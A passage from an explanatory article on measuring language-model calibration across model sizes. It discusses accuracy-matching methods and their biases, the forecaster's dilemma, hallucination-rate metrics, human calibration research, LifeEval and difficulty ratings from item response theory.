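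Reversals were generally much rarer when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points, but above that threshold their frequency did not keep rising as the gap grew. In the size comparisons, the GPT-OSS pair differed by less than 10 points on four of the five datasets, while the Qwen2.5 and Llama pairs always differed by at least 13. Something about GPT-OSS other than its small accuracy gaps could therefore explain part of the pattern.

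### Results by confidence measure

The scores in the study's appendix show which model gained from the matching, which a reversal rate does not, but they have some irregularities. For GPT-OSS, the matched scores in the size comparison are identical to those in the comparison of high and low reasoning effort, so they do not put the two sizes at equal accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, reweighting raises the ECE of the 20-billion-parameter model from 0.079 to 0.190, although this model is the less accurate of the pair and should have kept its raw score. For verbalized confidence, the printed scores give seven reversals out of 15, even if ties count as reversals, instead of the eight needed for the 53% rate.

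The next table therefore leaves out GPT-OSS. It shows in how many of ten comparisons the larger Qwen2.5 or Llama model had the lower ECE.

| Confidence measure | Raw | Shared outcomes | Reweighted | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 10 | 4 | 5, with 2 ties | 10 |
| P(True) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Sampling agreement | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0, with 2 ties |

In all four ties, the appendix gives identical scores for the two Qwen2.5 models, possibly by mistake. A few other scores also change after reweighting when they should have stayed the same, so small differences are weak evidence.

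The larger models did best on verbalized confidence, where their average lead in raw ECE was 17 points. That lead fell to about 2 points on shared outcomes and 3 after reweighting, but was still 10 on the shared pool. With sampling agreement, the larger models had no consistent advantage even before matching.

The larger Qwen2.5 model's lead in verbalized confidence almost disappeared both on shared outcomes and after reweighting, but the larger Llama model kept a lead of 8 to 17 points on all three reasoning tests. Matching removed the benefit of having fewer errors, so the Llama model's remaining lead is good evidence of an improvement that higher accuracy does not explain.

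With P(True), however, the smaller of the same two Llama models came out ahead by 12 to 26 points on the same three tests. This held both for matching on shared outcomes and for matching by reweighting. Whether the larger Llama looks better calibrated at equal accuracy therefore depends on how the evaluator asks about its confidence.

Yang and colleagues also found that all three measures gave lower confidence when both models were wrong than when both were right. Verbalized confidence separated the two groups least, and it was still near the top of the scale for many shared errors. Sampling agreement gave very high confidence to fewer shared errors.

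### How a calibrated model can lose

A more basic problem with matching is that it can make good calibration look bad. Confidence is a prediction of whether an answer will be right, but both shared outcomes and reweighting select or weight answers by whether they were right.

Suppose model A has 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B has 70% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident by ten percentage points. To match B's accuracy, an evaluator gives each of A's right answers a weight of 0.67 and each of its wrong answers a weight of 4. A's confidence is still 90%, but its weighted accuracy is now 60%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. B's ECE is still 0.10, which is now lower than A's.

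If the models are compared only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, the result depends on which questions they miss. If B misses every question that A misses, then out of 100 questions both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Accuracy on these 70 questions is 85.7%, which gives A an ECE of 0.043 and B an ECE of 0.157, so A is now better calibrated.

Yang and colleagues advise reading their three comparisons together. The comparisons disagree here, which would suggest that the result is uncertain. The researchers recommend reweighting as the default and shared outcomes as a check, and they take agreement between the two as a sign of a stable conclusion. In their experiments, the two agreed in 79.2% of cases on whether to reverse the raw ranking.

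Agreement is not always reassuring, however. Suppose model C gets the same questions right as B but has 86% confidence in every answer.

| | Raw ECE | ECE reweighted to 60% accuracy | ECE on shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% confidence, 90% right | 0 | 0.30 | 0.043 |
| B: 70% confidence, 60% right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.157 |
| C: 86% confidence, 60% right | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.003 |

C is overconfident by 26 points, but it scores better than the perfectly calibrated A in both matched comparisons. C scores so well on shared outcomes because that comparison leaves out the 30 questions that C gets wrong and A gets right, which make up three-quarters of C's errors.

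Unlike in this example, real larger models get some questions wrong that smaller models get right. On FreshQA, the two Llama models were both right or both wrong on only 55% of the questions. Only the larger model was right on about 31%, and only the smaller one on about 14%. Matching on shared outcomes removed both of these groups. Across all the model pairs and datasets, it kept a median of 78% of the questions.

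The reweighting penalty is easy to calculate. As the earlier formulas show, overconfidence at a target accuracy *t* is μ<sub>0</sub> − *t*(1 − μ<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>0</sub>), where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are mean confidence on right and wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, this must be zero at its actual accuracy *a*. Reweighting to a lower accuracy therefore gives it an ECE of

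$$\mu_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{a}\right)$$

For A, this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6/0.9), or 0.30. The penalty grows with the gap in accuracy, so a well-calibrated large model is more likely to lose its lead when the gap is wide. The higher rate of reversals above a gap of 0.1 could therefore mean that raw scores overstate large models' calibration because the models are more accurate, or that reweighting understates it.

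Wide gaps can also make the reweighted score less precise, because a few wrong answers then carry much of the weight. In the example, reweighting A's answers leaves about as much information as an unweighted sample half the size. In the study, the median loss was equivalent to dropping about 10% of the sample, and the worst was equivalent to dropping 86%.

### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting is meant to show how well calibrated a model would be if it were less accurate. It assumes that the distributions of confidence for the model's right answers and for its wrong answers would each stay the same at the lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues call this assumption conditional exchangeability.

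But a model usually becomes less accurate because the questions get harder, and a well-calibrated model should then become less confident. Suppose a model is 95% confident on each of 80 easy questions and gets 76 right. On each of 20 hard questions it is 50% confident, and it gets 10 right. It is perfectly calibrated and 86% accurate overall.

If a new test has more of the hard questions, so that the model's accuracy falls to 60%, its ECE will still be 0. Reweighting the original answers to 60% accuracy gives an ECE of 0.19, a misleading sign of serious overconfidence. This happens because reweighting also makes errors more common among the easy questions, where the model was rightly confident. Testing the prediction requires harder questions, chosen independently of the models' answers.

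Reweighting can still show how two models' confidence differs on right answers and on wrong ones. The reweighted Brier score, for example, is

$$t\,L_1 + (1-t)\,L_0$$

where *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>0</sub> are a model's average squared errors on its right and wrong answers. Both models get the same mix of the two, so neither gains from having fewer wrong answers. But the result says little about whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

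### The forecaster's dilemma

Weather forecasters and economists call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. People tend to judge forecasts after a disaster, which favors anyone who always predicts one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) mention the Italian seismologists tried for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The seismologists were later acquitted after an appeal to Italy's supreme court.

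The researchers showed the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and a second added 2.5 to each of those predictions. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the second. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

Lerch and colleagues also explain why weighting a score by the outcome causes trouble. A forecaster normally gets the best expected Brier score by giving the true probability, but multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome destroys this property. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, and right and wrong answers have weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub>, the best confidence to give becomes

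$$\frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}$$

With weights of 0.67 on its right answers and 4 on its wrong ones, A would get its best reweighted score by giving 60% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time.

The usual remedy is to group forecasts by predicted value. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias their evaluation, and recommends averaging the outcomes for each predicted value instead. Raw ECE does this within its bins, so it avoids the bias.

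The dilemma is mild when outcomes are easy to predict. In the simulation, the best forecaster ranked first even on the extreme outcomes once its information was good enough. Reweighting likewise penalizes a calibrated model in proportion to its confidence in wrong answers, so a model with near-zero confidence in its errors would lose almost nothing. The models in Yang and colleagues' study had much more confidence in their errors than that, so their losses after reweighting are hard to interpret. The larger Llama's remaining lead in verbalized confidence is easier to interpret, because reweighting cannot lower the ECE of a model that is overconfident at every level.

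### Rating a shared pool of answers

The shared pool avoids the forecaster's dilemma because both models rate the same answers, whether right or wrong. But rating a shared pool is a different task from judging one's own answers. A model that knows the capital of Australia can confidently reject "Sydney" even if it is poor at judging when its own answers are wrong. The larger models' lead on the shared pool could therefore come from knowing more.

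The shared pool can also change the ranking if models assign too much confidence to their own answers. Each model rates only its own answers in the other two comparisons, but the pool also includes the other model's answers, so a model strongly biased toward its own may score quite differently there.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for such a preference in six chat models. They showed each model a question from MMLU with one of the possible answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The answer was the same both times, but the models were more confident when it appeared to be their own. The table shows the increase in confidence in percentage points.

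| Model | P(True) | Written percentage | Verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

For the verbal rating, the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers.

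With P(True), the larger model in each family had the smaller rise, but with written percentages, the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models had much bigger rises than the smaller ones. A comparison limited to the models' own answers could therefore disadvantage either the smaller or the larger model, depending on the measure.

This probably explains only part of the difference in Yang and colleagues' results. Their prompt presented every answer as a "proposed answer", whichever model wrote it, so a model's own answer did not appear as its earlier reply. But the prompt included the full response, and a model may still give more weight to its own reasoning than to another model's.

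Sampling agreement creates a different kind of preference, because a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten has 100% confidence in that answer and none in any other. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Qwen2.5 72B rose from 0.117 on its own answers to 0.224 on the shared pool, while that of the 7B model fell from 0.089 to 0.078. A larger model that repeats its answers more consistently may therefore look worse calibrated when it has to rate other answers, even if its consistency is justified on most questions.

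### Hallucination rates

A widely published measure has the same weakness as matching on outcomes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge made for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to give no answer than a wrong one.

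The test's hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. With *i* wrong answers, *p* partly correct ones and *a* questions left unanswered, the rate is

$$\frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

The formula excludes the questions a model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest. Each model is therefore scored on its own set of questions, and a more knowledgeable model has a smaller set.

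Two perfectly calibrated models can have very different hallucination rates. Suppose both answer only when they are 90% confident, so both are right on 90% of the questions they answer. The first is 90% confident on all 100 questions. It answers them all and gets 10 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 10 out of 10, or 100%. The second is 90% confident on 50 questions and 10% confident on the rest. It answers only the first 50 and gets 5 wrong, so its rate is 5 out of the 55 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 9%. The first model's rate is higher because it has no low-confidence questions to decline.

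The original results contain a less extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. Haiku left many more questions unanswered, but its answers were no more reliable. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 58% of them were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

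The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version of the test, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, with a net score of 46. The model must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

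Gemini's answers were more reliable, since about 7% were wrong, against 24% of Claude's. But the hallucination rates, 11% and 69%, make the difference look about twice as large as it was. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The rate is more informative when two models have similar accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Turning a few wrong answers into right ones would have lowered the rate only slightly, so the newer model must have guessed far less often.

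## Tests in which difficulty is fixed from outside

When evaluators match models on right and wrong answers, a well-calibrated model can score worse because its own errors affect which answers are counted. Evaluators can avoid this by determining each question's difficulty without using the tested model's answers. They can use statistics that give the true probability of being right, or how other people or models did on the same questions. In the 1970s, psychologists ran into the same problem with people.

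### Whether people who know more are better calibrated

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked this question about people in a 1977 article, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips had described the experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). In most of them, people answered a question with two options, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They chose the option they thought likelier and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that they were right.

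People with no relevant knowledge were not calibrated at all. Some judged whether European or Asian children had made a set of drawings, and got 53% right. Others predicted from charts whether share prices would rise or fall, and got 47% right. In a test of telling European from American handwriting, people who first studied ten samples labelled by origin were much better calibrated than people who studied unlabelled samples. But they were also more accurate (71% against 51%), so this result, like a plot of calibration against model size, doesn't show whether calibration improved separately from accuracy.

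To separate knowledge from difficulty, the researchers took the answers of 50 psychology graduate students and divided the students by their scores and the questions by how often students got them right. The best students were clearly underconfident on the easy questions, and the worst students were clearly overconfident on the hard ones. The worst students were also slightly underconfident on the easy questions, getting 85% right with a mean confidence of 0.82, and the best students were slightly overconfident on the hard ones, getting 69% right with a mean confidence of 0.71. Both groups were therefore underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

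When the same answers are used to divide both people and questions, a question may count as hard only because these students happened to miss it. The researchers therefore built a hard test and an easy test, each with 50 questions from an earlier, larger test, and gave them to new groups of 48 and 45 people. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

Two further comparisons held accuracy fixed. In the first, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both and were no better calibrated in their own field. The second compared graduate students with the researchers' usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates. It paired 73 questions from one group with 73 from the other so that the share of right answers was the same in each pair. The graduate students were slightly better calibrated when they gave probabilities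 of 0.5 or 1, but the difference was small compared with the effect of difficulty.

On this evidence, people who know more are better calibrated mainly when their knowledge makes the questions easier. The last comparison is a useful template for studies of AI because it equalizes accuracy by giving the stronger group harder questions instead of counting its errors more heavily.

Later work on experts is less discouraging, but it doesn't hold accuracy constant. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were generally less overconfident than nonexperts and more confident in their right answers, but they were at least as confident in their wrong ones.

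### The hard-easy effect and random error

The hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, appears when confidence changes less than accuracy does. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and colleagues' experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 0.65 to 0.86. Confidence rose with accuracy (the correlation was 0.91), but not by enough. The answer format contributed a little, because if the lowest confidence allowed is 0.5, a group that is right 43% of the time must be overconfident by at least seven percentage points.

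Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error can produce the effect, even though it looks like a bias. Researchers who grouped judgments by the true probability of an event usually found underconfidence, while those who grouped them by stated confidence usually found overconfidence. Both of these apparently contradictory patterns can occur when people's underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated but reported with some random error.

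Suppose someone knows their exact chance of answering each question correctly, but random error shifts the log-odds of the number they report up or down by 2, with equal probability.

| True chance of being right | Reported after an upward error | Reported after a downward error | Mean reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.549 | 0.767 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.451 | 0.015 | 0.233 |

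Although the person has no tendency to err in one direction, their reports show a hard-easy effect when grouped by true chance, with underconfidence of 13 points on the easy questions and overconfidence of 13 points on the hard ones. This happens because a number near 1 can fall much further than it can rise, and the reverse is true near 0. If the same questions are grouped by reported confidence, and there are equally many easy and hard ones, the person is overconfident when sure. Reports above 0.85 average 0.933, but only 70% of those answers are right.

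Harvey (1997) objected that this account uses the word "overconfidence" for something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection matters more for explaining an effect of scale than for relying on the reported numbers. Answers given 93% confidence and right 70% of the time are equally misleading whatever the cause. But if a larger model's confidence merely contained less random error, its ECE would fall and its hard-easy effect would shrink, even if the smaller model had no general tendency to be too confident.

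### LifeEval, where the true probability is known

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies a question's difficulty while keeping everything else about it the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model must guess the age at which the person will die and state its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing to within 20 years is easy when the person has already reached 80, but guessing to within one year is hard at almost any age.

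The researchers scored each guess with life tables from the US Social Security Administration, which give the probability *q<sub>i</sub>* that a person who reaches age *i* will die at that age. From these they calculated *S<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that someone of sex *s* who has reached age *a* will live to age *i*. A guess of *k* years with a radius of *r* then has the following chance of being right:

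$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Using this probability instead of the usual mark of right or wrong removes most of the chance variation that inflates ECE on small tests. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question. These guesses have an average 56.8% chance of being right, which is the highest possible score on the test. A question's difficulty is one minus the best possible score on it.

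Eleven models answered up to 808 questions each. In the table, the hard-easy slope measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that always guesses well, a slope of 0 means confidence falls in step with the true probability, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| Model | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
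| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
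| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Ten of the eleven models were within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, but the highest ECE among them was more than ten times the lowest. Calibration can therefore vary widely between models with similar accuracy. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and the chat models 0.150.

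Across all eleven models, mean confidence was 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, although the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, so confidence rose by only 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. Random error could produce some of this shortfall, but not the high confidence of Claude Haiku 3. Its mean confidence was 80%, although its guesses had an average chance of 53% of being right. Unbiased error around that level would leave mean confidence near 50%.

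To check whether the models had memorized the life tables, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response used specific values from them. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from GPT-o3. These models may have looked up or calculated the probability instead of judging how uncertain they were. That is a sensible way to answer, but it provides little evidence about calibration on questions without such a table.

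Comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with GPT-4o avoids most of this problem. Both scored 54.5%, and only one response from Claude and none from GPT-4o showed strong evidence of memorized values. Claude's ECE was less than half of GPT-4o's, and its hard-easy slope was much lower. When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses without any sign of the tables, about 700 from each model, the ECEs hardly changed, at 0.037 for Claude and 0.084 for GPT-4o.

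These results do not show an effect of size. The researchers describe reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 as larger than the chat models, but R1 and the chat model V3 share a base model and have the same number of parameters. Their ECEs differ by a factor of four, which suggests that the difference comes from their training and from the reasoning R1 does before answering. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, so only the two Llama models can be compared directly by size.

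### Two sizes of Llama on six tests

On LifeEval, the larger Llama had the higher ECE, 0.185 against 0.142, although its guesses were better. This is evidence against a general benefit of size, but the smaller model's confidence was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, with a hard-easy slope of 0.94. Its ECE was lower because its confidence happened to stay around 60%, fairly close to the average true probability, so most of its overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones cancelled within the same bins. The larger model's confidence varied slightly more with difficulty but was too high, averaging 72%.

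A second test in the study, HaluEval, also fixes accuracy, by supplying the answers. Each question comes with a short passage and an answer that is either truthful or deliberately false, and the model only has to say how likely the answer is to be right. After the researchers removed unusable items, 52.12% of the answers were right, whichever model rated them. ECE nevertheless ranged from 0.02 for GPT-o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the answers an average confidence of 96%. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE on LifeEval was only 0.063.

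On HaluEval, the larger Llama was better calibrated than the smaller one, so the two tests that control accuracy or difficulty gave conflicting results on the effect of size. The next table adds the study's four ordinary tests, which cover logic puzzles (LSAT-AR), true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), reading comprehension (SAT-EN) and science (SciQ).

| Test | Share right, 8B → 70B | Mean confidence, 8B → 70B | ECE, 8B → 70B |
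|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 33.7% → 38.4% | 88.8% → 89.5% | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| BoolQ | 69.3% → 78.6% | 86.0% → 90.6% | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| SAT-EN | 83.8% → 91.9% | 85.5% → 85.8% | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| SciQ | 91.1% → 95.4% | 94.5% → 94.7% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| HaluEval | 52.1% (fixed) | 71.2% → 63.7% | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| LifeEval | 48.4% → 53.5% | 59.9% → 72.0% | 0.14 → 0.19 |

The larger model has lower ECE on all four ordinary tests. Its mean confidence is almost the same as the smaller model's on three of them and higher on the fourth, BoolQ, so the improvement comes from accuracy, at least on average. HaluEval is the only test on which the larger model was less confident, and its lower confidence there explains its lower ECE.

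HaluEval is also an imperfect test of how well a model knows its own limits. The prompt describes the ready-made answer as the model's own, so some of the overconfidence may come from the preference for their own answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in chat models. A model that understands the passage better will detect more of the false answers, but this reflects knowledge about the question rather than about itself.

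Among LifeEval responses without any sign of memorized tables, the larger Llama has the lower ECE, 0.093 against 0.116, which reverses the result for the full test. But this subset contains different questions for each model, and the larger model's questions were easier. Its average score rose from 53.5% on the full test to 66.3% on the subset, while its mean confidence rose only from 72.0% to 74.1%. Its ECE halved mainly because the questions were easier and its confidence barely changed.

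### Whether only larger models show the hard-easy effect

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models* that larger models, like people, were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, while small models were overconfident at every level of difficulty. Larger models may therefore be more cautious on easy tasks, or their confidence may work more like a person's.

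Higher accuracy could produce the same difference. On SciQ, the two Llama models had nearly the same mean confidence, but the smaller one was overconfident by 3.5 points and the larger one underconfident by 0.7, because the larger one got more answers right. On SAT-EN, the smaller model was overconfident by 1.7 points and the larger one underconfident by 6.1. Michael and colleagues noted that the smaller Llama was the only model that was not underconfident on these two easy tests, and suggested that its size was the reason. That may be so, but its size lowered its accuracy rather than raising its confidence, so the tests may not have been easy for a model that small.

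A follow-up study, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. When Llama was simply asked for an answer and a confidence number, its accuracy ranged from about 31% on expert chemistry to 90% on high-school biology. Its accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of about 81% on expert chemistry and 90% on high-school biology, so confidence rose by only about 9 points while accuracy rose by almost 60. The researchers concluded that the models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

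In another test, the model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them, and then gave its answers in reply to a separate prompt. For GPT-4o on the three expert-level subjects, this lowered the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16, while accuracy was about the same, at 49% and 48%. Changing how a model is asked for its confidence can therefore improve calibration more than many of the differences between model sizes. But for Llama on college biology, the same method raised ECE from 0.01 to 0.17, with accuracy unchanged at 90%.

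School level is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a language model. Claude got 49% of the high-school physics questions right and 52% of the college ones. If difficulty labels do not match how often models answer correctly, a model whose confidence does not vary with the labels may be more sensitive to difficulty than it seems.

### Estimates with a margin of error

LifeEval fixes the width of the interval and lets the model choose its confidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the confidence at 95%. They asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, and to give an interval that should contain the true value with that probability. A model that knows little can still be calibrated in this format if its intervals are wide enough.

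All the models were badly overconfident. Their intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the rate was 42.6% for Opus, the largest model, and 9.5% for Haiku, the smallest. This difference looks like strong evidence that larger models judge their uncertainty better.

But Opus was also far more accurate. Its typical estimate was off by about 23%, compared with about 91% for Haiku. If errors follow a bell curve and Opus's intervals capture 42.6% of true values, a model with errors four times as large and intervals of the same width would capture about 11%, which is close to Haiku's actual result. The calculation is rough because real percentage errors do not follow a bell curve, and because Haiku gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions while Opus almost always gave one. Still, the difference in accuracy could account for nearly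 the whole gap. If so, Haiku did not widen its intervals to allow for its larger errors, and there is no sign that Opus widened its own enough either.

### Rating questions by how other models do

Life tables exist for very few subjects. For ordinary tests, evaluators can rate difficulty from the results of many other models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver *j* an ability θ<sub>*j*</sub> and each question *i* a difficulty β<sub>*i*</sub>. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

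$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 88% when it does so by two. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the record of who got what right. If every solver has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives essentially the same order as ranking them by the share of solvers who got them wrong. The method is more useful when solvers have answered different questions, because it can distinguish a hard question from one that only weak solvers attempted.

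Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the Rasch model to rate the difficulty of questions in six tests, including ARC and MMLU-Pro. For each test, they collected the results of 4,354 to 5,870 language models from a public leaderboard and sorted the questions into ten equal bins by difficulty. To check the ratings, they ran models from the Qwen3 family, whose results had not been used to produce them. The accuracy of these models fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

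The ratings agreed poorly with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The highest correlation, 0.56, was with answer length in a set of mathematics problems. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. This is another reason to be cautious about studies that define hard and easy questions by school level.

Kordi and colleagues studied whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. They did not study calibration, but their bins would allow two kinds of comparison between a small and a large model. Suppose the small model has an ability of 0 and the large one an ability of 2.

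| Difficulty of the questions | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |

If both models answer the questions with a difficulty of 0, the large model is still more accurate, which can lower its ECE. To equalize accuracy, the evaluator has to compare the small model's results in the first row with the large model's in the second, as Lichtenstein and colleagues did when they compared undergraduates and graduate students on different questions. The large model would then have to lower its confidence to about 50% to be calibrated.

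This design doesn't penalize good calibration the way matching by outcome does. It can also expose a model that gives every question the same confidence. Such a model may look calibrated on the whole test but not in the separate bins.

The comparison would still have weaknesses. Hard questions can differ from easy ones in subject and style, and the hardest bin may include questions with a wrong answer key, where a confident, correct answer would be marked wrong. The Rasch model also assumes that the same questions are hard for all language models. The difficulty ratings must exclude the tested model's answers, or its errors would again affect which questions count as hard.

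In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. For each model, they measured a problem's difficulty by the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. They then checked which signs of uncertainty tracked that difficulty.

Models changed their answers to reworded problems more often when the problems were harder, with a correlation of 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on the other. The variety of answers over repeated attempts correlated with difficulty almost as strongly. The average uncertainty over individual tokens correlated much more weakly, at 0.26 and 0.24.

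The link with difficulty remained when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems that the model had solved, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42 for changed answers. A model's behavior can therefore reveal that a problem is hard even when the model gets it right, and its confidence would have to do the same for the model to be calibrated in every bin. The main results average over the models, though, so they do not show whether larger ones are more sensitive to difficulty. They also concern the ranking of problems, not whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time.

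### Comparing models partway through training

Developers sometimes save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint of a large model can be as accurate as the finished version of a small one, so comparing the two would hold accuracy fixed without selecting any answers. Models from one series also share their design and training text. None of the studies of model size described so far makes this comparison or compares the calibration of different sizes within bins of rated difficulty.

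The Pythia models would suit the purpose, because their developers released checkpoints for every size. The models would have to do better than chance on the test, as they do on the Wikipedia facts that Zhu and colleagues used but not on MMLU.

Even this comparison would not isolate size completely, because the large model's early checkpoint was trained on less text than the finished small model, and more training can lower ECE, as it did for Pythia on MMLU. Shorter training could therefore explain a higher ECE in the large model's checkpoint, but a lower ECE despite less training would considerably strengthen the case for an effect of size.

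## Measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers

Small and large models rarely have the same accuracy on the same questions, and the methods for equalizing accuracy have drawbacks. Another approach is to split a model's score into parts and check whether the part that measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers improves with size.

### The parts of the Brier score

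The Brier score has three parts, as Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain. With *a* for overall accuracy and the same bins as in ECE, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

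Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The formula is exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

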